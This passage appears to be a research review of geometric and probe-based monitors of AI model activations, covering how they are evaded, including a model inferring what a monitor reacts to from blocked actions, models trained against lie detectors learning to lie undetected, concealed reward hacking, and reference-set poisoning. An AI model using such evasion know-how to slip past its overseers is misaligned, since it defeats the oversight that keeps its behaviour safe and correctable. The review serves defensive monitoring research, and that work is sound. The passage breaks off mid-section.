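Ma and colleagues had explained informally why LID should rise. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a proof. Let s be the distance between a point's original and altered positions, and y the distance from the altered position to some ordinary reference point, with y larger than s. If F(r) is the probability that a data point lies within distance r of the altered position, then

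ln[F(y)/F(s)] / ln(y/s + η) ≤ LID ≤ ln[F(y)/F(s)] / ln(y/s − η),

where η is a small positive number. When η is close to zero, both sides reduce to the earlier formula that recovers a dimension from the counts in two balls.

Weerasinghe and colleagues conclude that larger changes produce higher LID, but the bounds are only consistent with a rise and do not guarantee one. Increasing s makes the denominators smaller by bringing y/s closer to 1, but it also makes the numerators smaller by bringing F(s) closer to F(y). If the data fill a flat sheet evenly and the change moves a point along the sheet, F(r) grows as r² and the formula gives a dimension of 2 however far the point moves. To guarantee a rise in LID, the change would also have to move the point away from the data.

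Weerasinghe and colleagues altered 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 by increasing amounts, and both the bounds and the estimated LID rose on average. About 94% of the changes on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10 led away from the reference point. They used only one kind of attack, so the experiment cannot show that other kinds behave the same way.

The proof assumes that there are many data points, and that LID exists, is positive and varies continuously around the altered position. This requires some probability of finding data within any distance of that position, however small. A picture off the surface of natural images would have an empty gap around it, so LID would not be defined there. The assumption therefore fits poorly with the explanation it is meant to support, unless real data are spread thinly through the whole space.

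Ma and colleagues' measurements also cast doubt on size as the explanation. Their simplest attack changed CIFAR-10 pictures by an average distance of 2.74, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and was detected with an AUROC of 0.82. The strongest changed them by only 0.37 on average, yet its AUROC was 0.99. If larger changes were easier to detect, one would expect the opposite, though the comparison is imperfect because each test also included noisy pictures with changes of matching size.

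In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a newer theory, covering distance as well as dimension, for models that match images with text. They assume that activations follow bell-shaped distributions, that clean activations lie within a distance α of a surface, and that adversarial ones lie more than 3α from it. They then derive that an adversarial activation is, on average, farther from a random clean activation than its original was. The conclusion is plausible, but they have assumed most of what an operator would want to know, namely that the attack moves activations far from the surface.

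*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) shows, also theoretically, that a smaller change is enough to alter the order of a point's neighbours where LID is already high. High LID is therefore a sign of vulnerability before any attack. This does not imply that an attack raises LID, though the result is easy to mistake for support for that claim.

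Even the expected direction of the difference depends on what one measures. In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) estimated the dimension of gradients, which describe how the network's error would respond to small changes in its weights. They expected this dimension to be lower for adversarial images than for natural ones, and reported a consistent difference that separates the two. As they define it, the gradient depends on the image's true label, which a runtime monitor does not have.

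### A failed attack and a robust monitor

Ma and colleagues also tested premise 5 directly. They ran an adaptive attack, designed to produce both a wrong label and a low LID score, on 1,000 normal pictures. The attack failed on 100% of MNIST, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 and 97.2% of SVHN pictures when the detector used one layer, and it failed every time against the full detector. They concluded that an attacker who takes LID into account does not make detection harder.

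If an attack fails on all of 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, its success rate on similar pictures is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that attack. A different attack might succeed on every picture, however many times the first one fails.

The result was also suspect because the attack had no limit on how much it could change a picture. It could have turned the frog into an ordinary photograph of a truck, which the network would label "truck" and which would have a normal LID. Successful attacks therefore existed, and a failure rate near 100% meant that the search could not find them. Athalye and colleagues traced the problem to the score's dependence on which stored pictures are nearest. These neighbours change as the picture changes, so the search had poor guidance about which direction to take.

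The detector was not unusual in this respect. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the same conference and found that seven, including this one, had seemed robust because they hindered the search. They got past six of the seven completely and the other partly. They list several signs of a weak search:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker who knows less about the system does better than one who knows more.
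- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the search missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not increase the success rate.

These signs help interpret the adaptive tests of GeoDetect, whose authors include two of Ma's 2018 co-authors. In 16 of 20 tests, the mean distance to the nearest neighbours had an AUROC above 0.96 when the attack ignored the monitor. When the attack tried to lower that distance, the AUROC in those 16 tests fell to between 0.51 and 0.74. Under a similar attack, the LID detector's AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.95. An AUROC of 0.32 means that the detector usually rates an altered image as more normal than a clean one. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as robust.

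In five of the 20 LID tests, detection improved when the attack tried to lower LID. An attacker who knows about the monitor can always ignore it, and so should never do worse than one who doesn't. The monitor's settings differed between the two versions of those five tests, which may explain some of the improvement. Any remaining improvement suggests that the attack's search was weak, and a better search might bring the higher detection figures down. The low figures are firmer evidence, because a single successful attack is enough to show that a monitor can fail.

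## Why optimization against a monitor changes the problem

Premises 1 to 4 concern how a monitor performs on the bad inputs that happen to arrive, whereas Premise 5 concerns the bad input with the lowest score, because an attacker needs to find only one input that gets past the monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests, and each rewording of a request has an independent 1% chance of getting through. A user who tries 100 rewordings has a 63% chance of success, and one who tries 300 has a 95% chance. Neither needs to know how the monitor works. The LID detector for images had a similar gap, catching nearly every adversarial image of some kinds but almost none of another.

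### Four sources of pressure

Optimization pressure can come from users, from people who supply training data, from developers and from the model itself. They differ in what they can see and what they can change:

| Source | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| A user | The model's answers and refusals; with public weights, its activations too | The prompt and any attached files |
| A supplier of training data | The examples supplied and the finished model's answers | Some of the training examples and, through them, the weights |
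| Developers | Everything | The weights, the training objective and the choice of version to release |
| The model | Its context, which may include earlier verdicts of the monitor | Its own activations and outputs during a session |

On a hosted service, a single user learns little from each attempt. But people share prompts that work, so many users who each try a few can add up to a long search. Developers of detectors often plan for an attacker who knows much more. For example, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has both the model's weights and the detector.

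Unlike a user, who has to work with a finished model, a supplier of training data can alter the model itself, often before the operator has built the monitor. The operator then collects reference activations from the altered model. In two such cases, Min and colleagues' monitor missed most of the triggered prompts.

Developers have the most power over the model and can optimize it against the monitor without meaning to defeat it. They may retrain a model on the cases its monitor flagged, or release whichever of ten versions raises the fewest alarms. Both choices favour low monitor scores, which can occur either because the behaviour has improved or because the monitor no longer detects it.

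The model itself could optimize against the monitor during a long session. When a monitor blocks a software agent's action, the agent's context usually records that something went wrong. If the model could infer from these records what the monitor reacts to, and adjust its activations accordingly, it could evade the monitor without any change to its weights.

### Many states, one score

Let h be an activation, s(h) its score and τ the alarm threshold. Let B be the set of all activations that lead to the bad behaviour and that the source of pressure can bring about. The monitor withstands every possible search only if

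s(h) > τ for every h in B.

One exception is enough to defeat it, however rare that exception is in ordinary traffic.

A geometric score condenses thousands of coordinates into a few numbers, which leaves room for many exceptions. An LID estimate from five neighbours depends on just five distances. In three-dimensional space, the points at a fixed distance from one reference point form a two-dimensional spherical surface, and fixing the distance to a second point normally reduces this to a one-dimensional circle. Each further distance normally removes one more dimension. With 4,096 coordinates, the activations at fixed distances from five reference points therefore normally form a 4,091-dimensional surface. They all have the same LID estimate and k-th neighbour distance, as long as those five points remain the nearest.

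Using 500 neighbours would still leave 3,596 dimensions. Reading more layers doesn't remove the problem either, because a monitor that records one number at each of 32 layers reduces 131,072 coordinates to 32.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) uses the term "obfuscated activations" for states that a monitor scores as normal even though the behaviour it should detect is present. Counting dimensions does not prove that such states exist. Most activations on the 4,091-dimensional surface might result in gibberish, and a user can reach only those that some sequence of tokens produces. Even a monitor that reads a single number could be perfect if the bad behaviour depended only on that number.

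### Whether the behaviour forces the geometry

Defenders of geometric monitors can argue that bad behaviour may require an unusual internal state. Bailey and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which only activations along one "harmfulness direction" can produce harmful output. No attack could then produce harmful output and also evade a probe that measured that direction.

This reply is weak for plain errors and misgeneralization because a mislabelled picture, such as the sheep in the meadow, can lie among ordinary examples of the wrong class.

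The reply is more convincing for long and difficult outputs, because a model can hardly write working attack code without representing what the code is meant to do. Bailey and colleagues found that on a demanding task, writing code in the database language SQL, a model made more errors when its activations no longer revealed that it was writing SQL. On harmful requests, however, they found activation states that evaded the monitor and were close to benign ones, and they kept finding new evasive states after more than 70 rounds of retraining the monitor.

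A model can also represent a subject without producing an unusual activation. It has to represent break-ins whether it is helping a security engineer or a burglar. The activations for the two requests may differ in ways that a probe can learn to detect, even though they are close enough for a neighbourhood statistic to treat them alike.

Experiments that train a model against a probe help show how much a behaviour constrains the model's internal representations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started with language models that complied with harmful requests and trained them to lower a harmfulness probe's score. When the probe stayed fixed, the training penalty fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A new probe fitted to the trained model could still distinguish harmful from harmless text. *Probe-based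 Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that new probes reached high accuracy after models were trained against earlier ones.

The objection therefore seems partly right, because some trace of harmfulness survived the training. But the trace was no longer where the original probe measured it, and finding it again required labelled examples, which a geometric monitor is meant to work without. A new reference set would help only if harmful activations still lay some distance from harmless ones, and a probe's accuracy does not establish that. The new harmfulness probes were also trained on prewritten replies, so their accuracy does not show that they would detect harmful text the model wrote itself.

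### When developers train on the score

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a simple mathematical model to work out when a penalty for detected cheating leads to concealed cheating. Cheating here means earning the reward for a task without doing it. Success earns 1, and a cheat that the monitor detects earns nothing. The monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability d_K. Cheating costs k, and concealing it costs a further c. The average payoffs are

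open cheating: 1 − d_O − k,

concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k.

Concealed cheating earns more whenever d_O − d_K > c. Giving up earns 0, so if the AI system knows that it cannot solve a task honestly, the penalty stops it from cheating only if d_K > 1 − c − k.

Suppose the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating, and that cheating lowers the net reward by 0.05 and concealing it by another 0.05. The expected net reward is then 0.05 for open cheating and 0.50 for concealed cheating, so training favours concealment. On impossible tasks, the alarm rate drops from 90% to 40% although the system cheats as often as before. Giving up would be the better choice only if the monitor detected more than 90% of concealed cheating.

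The penalty works better on tasks the system is confident it can solve, where the penalty can restore honest work. Hochberg also says nobody has tested whether the payoff conditions apply to training language models. According to Hochberg, OpenAI avoids this pressure by leaving training rewards unchanged for samples its misalignment monitors flag.

Hochberg's reanalysis of 266 published training runs found more mixed results. The developers had trained models to write code, with penalties of varying strength, or none, based on a deception probe's scores. Much better performance on a visible test than on additional hidden ones suggests that a model is satisfying the test without doing the task. This gap exceeded 30 percentage points in 72% of runs without a penalty, 53% with the weakest penalty and 14% with the strongest. Stronger penalties went with better behaviour, but low probe scores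 did not reliably indicate it. Of the 67 runs with low scores on both the trained model's activations and the original model's, 33 still had a gap above 10 points.

Whether training produces honesty or evasion can depend on details that have little to do with anyone's intentions. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector to help label training data. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. If the detector catches a share t of lies, and the model cannot tell which, the average lie is worth

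2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

so honesty pays once t exceeds one third. If the model learns which lies the detector misses, however, each of those lies is worth 2, whatever the detector's average performance was at the start.

Cundy and Gleave found that some models trained against a lie detector learned to evade it and lied in more than 85% of their answers, while others became honest. Honesty was more likely with a more accurate detector or a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. When models learned from fixed pairs of answers instead of their own attempts, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Training on fixed pairs gives a model less opportunity to find answers that the detector misses.

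Training on a monitor's score does not always teach evasion, and it can improve behaviour if the monitor changes along with the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* kept updating its probes during training, and harmful compliance fell. In a separate experiment, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. However, the models trained against harmfulness rarely refused outright, and many of their replies were broken text. The probe's score penalized certain activations but did not measure the quality of the answer.

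### Choosing between models by the score

Developers can also leave the monitor out of training and use it only to decide which finished models to keep. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this is much safer. In its example, 10% of the models that developers train are aligned, meaning that they pursue the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers discard every model that fails and start again with another training idea, the probability that a model which passes is aligned is

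(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

If developers train each model to pass instead of discarding those that fail, and a small change to the weights is enough to pass, the probability that a passing model is aligned probably stays near the original 10%. Because only 18% of models pass without such training, developers who discard failures would have to train five or six models on average to get one that passes. The benefit of discarding also depends on what share of models is aligned to begin with. If only 1% are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the probability to only about 2%.

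The calculation assumes that each new model is an independent attempt. A reader of the post objected that alignment ideas may mostly succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less. Developers also tend to use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which makes selection more like training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, similarly argues against sharply dividing measures into those for training and those for validation, and says that some are better held back and others better used in training.

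In the example, half of the models that pass are misaligned, and running the same test again would detect none of them. If a developer chooses a model because a monitor raised few alarms, that monitor will probably miss a larger share of the model's faults at runtime than it missed before. A second monitor that played no part in the choice would give better evidence, provided it does not miss the same faults.

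### From a detector to a classifier

The many-states argument gives a reason to doubt a monitor, but it doesn't help judge a particular claim of robustness. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a way to judge such claims for images by proving that if a robust detector exists, so does a robust classifier.

A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered picture within distance ε of x, either rejects the picture or still gives the correct label. From such a detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that is right about every altered picture x̂ within half that distance, ε/2:

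1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts it, return the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that picture.

If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different picture x′, but by the triangle inequality

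d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector never accepts a wrongly labelled picture within ε of x, so the label of x′ is also correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The theorem lets researchers compare a new detector with the best known classifiers, which they have tested more thoroughly. One detector for CIFAR-10 pictures mislabelled 5% of clean pictures, wrongly rejected up to 20%, and missed up to 19% of altered pictures within distance 4. Even if these errors all fell on different pictures, the detector would be robust on 56%. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with at least 56% accuracy at distance 2, but the best one Tramèr knew of achieved 10%.

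Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. For example, the results for Ma and colleagues' LID detector on handwritten digits implied a classifier with at least 99% accuracy at a distance where the best existing one achieved 72%. Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, so the most likely explanation is that a stronger search would have found exceptions.

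### What the theorem does not cover

The classifier in the proof is far too slow to use, because its second step may have to search an astronomical number of pictures. A detector's developers could therefore accept the theorem but deny that it has practical implications. Tramèr replies that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of training data than by computing power, and the construction needs no additional data. The claim about what limits robust classifiers is a judgement about current methods, not part of the proof. An implausible result is a reason to look for a stronger attack, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

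The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it.

Prompts pose a more basic problem because they have no natural distance limit. Counting changed words gives a distance, but users can change as many words as they like, for example by putting the same request in a story or another language. The theorem also assumes that every input within the limit has the same correct label, but a change as small as deleting the word "not" can reverse the correct answer.

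Judging whether requests are harmful is already a classification task, so the theorem would add little for a monitor that does this, even with a suitable distance. The theorem also concerns changes to a trained network's inputs, so it does not cover pressure that developers or data suppliers apply during training.

### Evasion results for language models

In experiments on language models, Bailey and colleagues often reduced a probe's recall from 100% to 0% while 90% of their jailbreaks still worked, and defeated detectors of out-of-distribution activations. The models trained with reinforcement learning in *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) evaded monitors that used the mean or median of the token scores, but not monitors that used the highest score or learned how much weight to give each token. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie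 and Erfani (2026) found that ordinary models did not evade monitors through prompting alone, but after fine-tuning, detection fell from 100% to 4%, even for concepts held out of that training.

None of these studies tested LID on a language model's activations. Yung and colleagues used LID to detect hostile prompts, but measured it in a separate small network. The results for out-of-distribution detectors are the most relevant of the three, because those detectors also learn only from ordinary inputs. Bailey and colleagues' detectors included one based on Mahalanobis distance. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, the local outlier factor and Mahalanobis distance succeeded and failed on nearly the same sets of questions, so there is little reason to expect a neighbourhood statistic to be safe where Mahalanobis distance is not. But that comparison involved no optimization pressure, and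 two scores that usually agree could still have different weaknesses.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether a geometry-based monitor still works when an attacker optimizes against it. At each layer, their detector sorts stored benign and malicious prompts by distance from the new prompt and records how high the nearest benign prompts rank. Under the researchers' own adaptive attack, it still caught 76% of jailbreaks on one model and 85% on another, with false positive rates of 5% and 4%. Four other detectors that read internal signals caught between 0% and 28% when each faced an attack designed for it.

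This is the best evidence that a neighbourhood statistic can remain partly useful under optimization pressure, but it may not apply to LID. The ranking uses labelled malicious prompts as well as trusted ones, whereas an LID monitor normally has only the trusted ones. LID also ignores the scale of the distances, so it gives the same score to some states that a distance measure would distinguish. Ranks also change abruptly, which can make states that evade the monitor harder to find without eliminating them. Athalye and colleagues found that the LID detector for images had seemed robust for a similar reason. The 76% and 85% figures are therefore better read as upper limits, since a stronger attack could lower them.

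The evasion results apply most directly to models with public weights and to developers who train on a monitor's score, since in both cases the information needed to search for an evasion is available. They do not show that ordinary users could evade a monitor. Gupta and Jenner changed the model's weights and describe their work mainly as a stress test, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues also had to train their models before evasion succeeded. Some of Bailey and colleagues' attacks needed less access, but even those relied on the monitor's score, which a hosted service can keep hidden.

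## What a monitor would need to keep working

Hiding the score protects a monitor from users only until someone builds a good enough copy, and it does not protect the monitor from pressure that arises in the company's own training. To keep working, a monitor must meet five requirements. Evading it should make the bad behaviour less effective. It should depend on information that attackers lack. Other monitors should catch what it misses. Developers should keep its score out of training, and someone has to keep its reference data and thresholds up to date.

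### Evasion should weaken the behaviour

If low-scoring activations also produce worse attack code, an attacker gains less by finding them. Bailey and colleagues found that models with obfuscated activations wrote worse SQL code. Performance may not drop on easy tasks, because many different activations can lead to the same short answer. To write a long database query, the model must keep track of tables, column names and conditions, which probably leaves fewer ways to change the activations without causing a mistake.

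An attacker may tune against the monitor even if doing so greatly lowers the success rate, because the attacker cares about the share of attempts that both succeed and go unnoticed. Suppose 80% of attempts produce working code and the monitor misses 10% of those, so 8% of all attempts succeed unnoticed. If tuning halves the success rate to 40% but raises the share missed to 60%, then 24% of all attempts succeed unnoticed, three times as many as before.

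The layer a monitor reads may affect how closely its score follows the model's behaviour. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a customer-service assistant whose users tried to talk it out of its role. In the model Qwen3-4B, a simple classifier could distinguish attacks from ordinary questions at every layer. For runs in which the model had complied with an attack, the researchers replaced its activations with the average from runs in which it had resisted. This had little effect in the first half of the network, but at layer 24 of 36 it turned compliance into refusal about 90% of the time. A detector at layer 24 had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.888 at the first layer. It also detected every attack with disguised spelling, while the first-layer detector detected 13%.

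Only a few directions at that layer mattered much. Changing the activations along eight directions, out of 2,560 coordinates, reversed compliance in 81% of cases, while replacing the activations entirely reversed it in 90.5%. A plain neighbourhood statistic adds up differences over all the coordinates. Most of those differences seem to have little influence on whether the model complies, so the statistic could fall a long way without weakening the attack.

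Measuring distances only along the eight directions would tie the score more closely to the behaviour, but Wen and colleagues needed examples of both compliance and refusal to find those directions. On two public collections with more varied wording, replacing the activations reversed compliance in only about 12% of cases, and changing a single token's activation had a weaker effect in reasoning models and agents.

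### A secret that attackers cannot rebuild

Many monitors are fixed functions, and some are public, so an attacker can test prompts on a private copy without the provider seeing the failed attempts. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, make the monitor depend on a secret key instead:

1. Use the key to draw a random direction for each of several layers.
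2. Fine-tune the model on responses labelled harmful or harmless. Training turns the activations towards the secret directions during harmful responses and away from them during harmless ones, while a penalty keeps the model's word probabilities close to the original's.
3. During use, calculate the cosine similarity between each token's activation and the secret direction, and add it up over the layers to get cₜ. Combine the tokens of the response into one score, T = Σ aₜcₜ / Σ aₜ, where the weight aₜ grows towards the end of the response.
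4. Raise an alarm if T exceeds a threshold set on harmless responses.

The cosine between two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A copy of the monitor with a different key therefore measures something almost unrelated to what the original measures.

In the threat model, the attacker knows the method, has the original model, can send unlimited prompts to the deployed model, and can build copies of the monitor with other keys. The attacker does not know the real key and cannot see whether the real monitor has raised an alarm.

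When the real monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless responses, attacks tuned on a copy with a different key got 37% of harmful responses past it. Comparable attacks got 79% and 85% past two text classifiers and 93% past an ordinary activation probe. Tuning against several keys did not help the attacker. Of 1,000 candidate attacks, 16 passed four monitors with different keys, and six of those also passed a fifth. The fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on standard benchmarks by at most 2.2 percentage points.

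The advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. The same type of attack got 68% of harmful responses past the monitor when the attacker knew nothing about it. An informed attacker can always ignore what they know, so 68% is a fairer measure of the monitor's weakness than 37%. The most successful attack tested got 88% past the better of the two text classifiers.

Secrecy also limits what the provider can do with an alarm. If the system blocks every flagged response immediately, the user learns the monitor's verdict, which the threat model assumes users cannot see. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the detector. Logging alarms and acting on them later would reveal less, but would let the harmful response through.

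A private reference set would probably not serve as such a key. An attacker could collect another set of ordinary prompts, whose activations should have a similar distribution and so rank new inputs in much the same order. Domenichelli and colleagues found that rankings of text excerpts by local dimension changed little across five reference sets. This stability makes the rankings reliable but also makes them easier for an attacker to reproduce. The ordinary probe in the watermarking study had the same weakness, since access to an independently trained copy raised the evasion rate from 75% to 93%.

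Choosing a layer at random hides even less, because an attacker can test every layer of a 32-layer model. Drawing a new layer for each request would make the result less predictable. An input that passes at 24 of the 32 layers would pass 75% of the time, but six times in a row only 18% of the time. However, every layer in the draw would have to detect failures well, and Min and colleagues' monitor missed far more triggered prompts when it used a single layer than when it combined them all.

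An operator could also measure distances along a secret set of random directions. If there were enough directions to preserve the distances between activations, the result would be close to the ordinary score, which an attacker can estimate. Using only a few would make the score harder to predict but would also lose much of the signal. Watermarking avoids this problem because fine-tuning puts the signal into the secret direction, but the fine-tuning requires labelled examples of harmful responses.

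### Signals that fail for different reasons

A second monitor helps only if it catches inputs that the first one misses. When Wen and colleagues tuned inputs against their layer-24 detector, its recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 1.00 to 0.48, and the model still complied. A separate text classifier's recall fell only from 0.625 to 0.600. They conclude that the activation detector is a complementary signal and not a defence on its own.

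If the system raised an alarm whenever either detector did, it would catch between 60% and 100% of these tuned inputs, or 79% if the two detectors miss inputs independently, but its false positive rate could be as high as 10%. These figures don't apply to an attacker who knows about both detectors, since that attacker could tune inputs against both.

The benefit also depends on how the operator connects the monitors. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues use, the larger model receives only inputs on which the probe is uncertain. This saves computation, but an input tuned to get a low probe score never reaches the larger model. Sending the larger model a small random sample of the traffic that the probe passes would catch some of these inputs. If the sample is 1% and the larger model flags 60% of the harmful requests it checks, someone who sends 200 harmful requests past the probe has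 a 70% chance of triggering at least one alarm.

Different tools that read the same activations may fail together. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can evade simple probes and three other tools for interpreting their activations. Two geometric scores may also fail together, as the close correlation between the local outlier factor and Mahalanobis distance suggested. A monitor that reads the text, runs the code a model writes or looks for patterns across a user's account uses different evidence. A neighbourhood statistic is a more promising addition to one of these monitors than to another geometric score, but its value depends on how many more failures it catches at the same total false positive rate.

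### Keeping the score out of training

Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments showed that training on a monitor's score can produce either honesty or evasion, and that a low score alone is not enough to tell which. A developer might therefore use one monitor in training and hold back another to check the result. Alfano and colleagues want to investigate whether probe scores can serve as a training signal, and call robustness to such optimization an open question.

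A monitor can become less reliable if its score influences the training data, even when the score is kept out of the reward. Suppose 1% of a company's stored conversations contain bad behaviour, and the company filters them using a monitor with 90% recall before training its next model on the rest. The share of bad conversations falls to about 0.1%, but every one that remains is of a kind the monitor missed. If the new model picks up any bad behaviour from them, the same monitor is likely to miss it again. Filtering may still be worthwhile, but a different monitor should then check the new model.

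Geometric scores carry an additional risk because developers may want to change the geometry for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Kazanskii penalized high dimension to make a network generalize sooner, and Sobieski and colleagues lowered local dimension to reduce faults in generated images. A developer who did something similar to a language model would be training it to score low on a dimension-based monitor, perhaps without knowing that a colleague relied on one. The company would need to record every quantity its training optimizes, including those that seem unrelated to safety.

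### Reference sets and thresholds that stay current

A monitor can stop working when developers update the model but not the monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two language models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways, tested the old probes on the new activations, and counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

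Storing the model's weights at lower precision caused a large drop in probe performance in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, and fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, probes for personal information had the most large drops, in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated safe from unsafe requests. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. In a follow-up test, realigning the activations without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

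Duan did not test neighbourhood statistics, but they would face a similar problem. If an update shifts all the activations away from the old reference set, distances will rise for good and bad inputs alike, and the monitor will probably raise many false alarms. These are inconvenient, but harder to overlook than a probe that stops detecting anything without warning. Recomputing the reference set and threshold from trusted texts would repair the monitor, and this also requires no examples of failure.

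The software that runs the model can also make a monitor out of date. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source tool for running probes on live traffic. One popular serving engine returns a layer's output in two parts, and a program that reads only the first part gets activations very different from those the probe was trained on. The tool therefore has a release test that compares the activations from two serving engines token by token. A geometric monitor needs the same check, because its stored activations are useful only if new ones come from exactly the same place in the model.

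The right threshold depends on what users ask as well as on the model. Alfano and colleagues took a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions and applied it unchanged to new material. It flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in their main test, 5.7% of isolated harmless questions about cybersecurity, and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions but only 78.7% of isolated harmful requests. If a service gained many new users who made different kinds of requests, the same threshold could produce ten times as many false alarms per session, or a tenth as many.

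Refreshing the reference set can contaminate it. The most convenient source is recent traffic that the monitor did not flag, but this includes every bad request it missed. A local score is especially sensitive to this. If it uses 20 neighbours, 20 bad examples close together are enough to make their part of the space look ordinary, though they make up only 0.13% of a reference set of 15,000. So few points would hardly change a mean and covariance computed from the whole set. Reviewers would have to check about 2,100 randomly chosen entries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 bad examples.

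A safer approach is to build the reference set from texts of known origin, remove near-duplicates and limit how many entries can come from any one account. The operator could also keep the old reference set and, after each refresh, score a fixed collection of bad examples against both the old and new sets. A sudden fall in their scores would suggest something similar to them had entered the new set. None of this helps if the model misbehaves on the trusted texts, as in the two backdoor cases that Min and colleagues excluded from their averages.

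### A test that could expose a weak monitor

An evaluation should begin by stating its threat model: what the attacker can see and change, how many attempts the attacker gets, and what counts as success. Otherwise, readers can mistake a test on old attacks for a test of robustness. Aremu and colleagues specify most of this, so it is easy to see where their result stops applying.

Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks that an automated agent from Gray Swan had found against Reflection AI's model Beam. With their probe running, the share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. They point out that the agent never received feedback from the probe, so it couldn't adapt. Even so, 16 of 88 harmful goals still had at least one attack that succeeded unnoticed, compared with 77 before, which the overall rate doesn't show.

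People who did not build the monitor should run the adaptive tests. The local-dimension detector for images withstood its developers' adaptive attack but did badly when Athalye and colleagues tested it. Outsiders have more reason to keep searching after a first attack fails, and they are less likely to share the developers' assumptions about where the monitor is strong. The testers should also report results for attacks that ignored the monitor, because if an attack designed to evade the monitor does worse than one that ignored it, this suggests that the search was weak.

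The main result should be recall at a low false positive rate, because false alarms outnumber true ones when bad requests are rare. AUROC can hide a serious loss of recall. Across all the updates Duan tested, the median AUROC of the high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014, but their median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 0.117.

Such a measurement requires many harmless cases. Wen and colleagues used 100 deliberately difficult questions, so a 5% false positive rate means five flagged questions, and a rate of 0.1% would be impossible to measure. A language model tested by Alfano and colleagues flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the upper limit on its false positive rate was still 0.12%. To show that a monitor's rate is below 0.1%, an operator therefore needs several thousand representative sessions, even if the monitor makes no mistakes on them.

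The test data should mix domains, lengths and languages. A single threshold should apply to the whole mixture unless the real system can distinguish these kinds of input. The harmless cases should cover the same subjects as the harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues included harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, and drew all their test sets from different distributions than the training and validation data.

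The same tests should be run on simple baselines, which for a geometric monitor include prompt length, how improbable the words are, Mahalanobis distance and a text classifier. If the monitor uses local dimension, the baselines should also include the k-th neighbour distance. Comparing the monitor with a labelled probe would show how much accuracy the operator gives up by not collecting labels.

For image detectors, Tramèr's reduction is another way to check whether a claimed result is plausible. The check needs the detector's false positive and false negative rates at a single threshold, so it cannot be applied to a paper that reports only an AUROC. It agrees well with mathematically proven results, where the best accuracy was 39% for a classifier at one distance and 37% for a detector at twice that distance.

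### How monitors in use compare

The monitors closest to everyday use learn from labelled failures. Kramár and colleagues, whose work of January 2026 informed the probes that Google runs in Gemini, had cybersecurity experts label short prompts as attacks or harmless requests. The table gives the share of errors for a plain linear probe, for the design they selected for further tests, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text:

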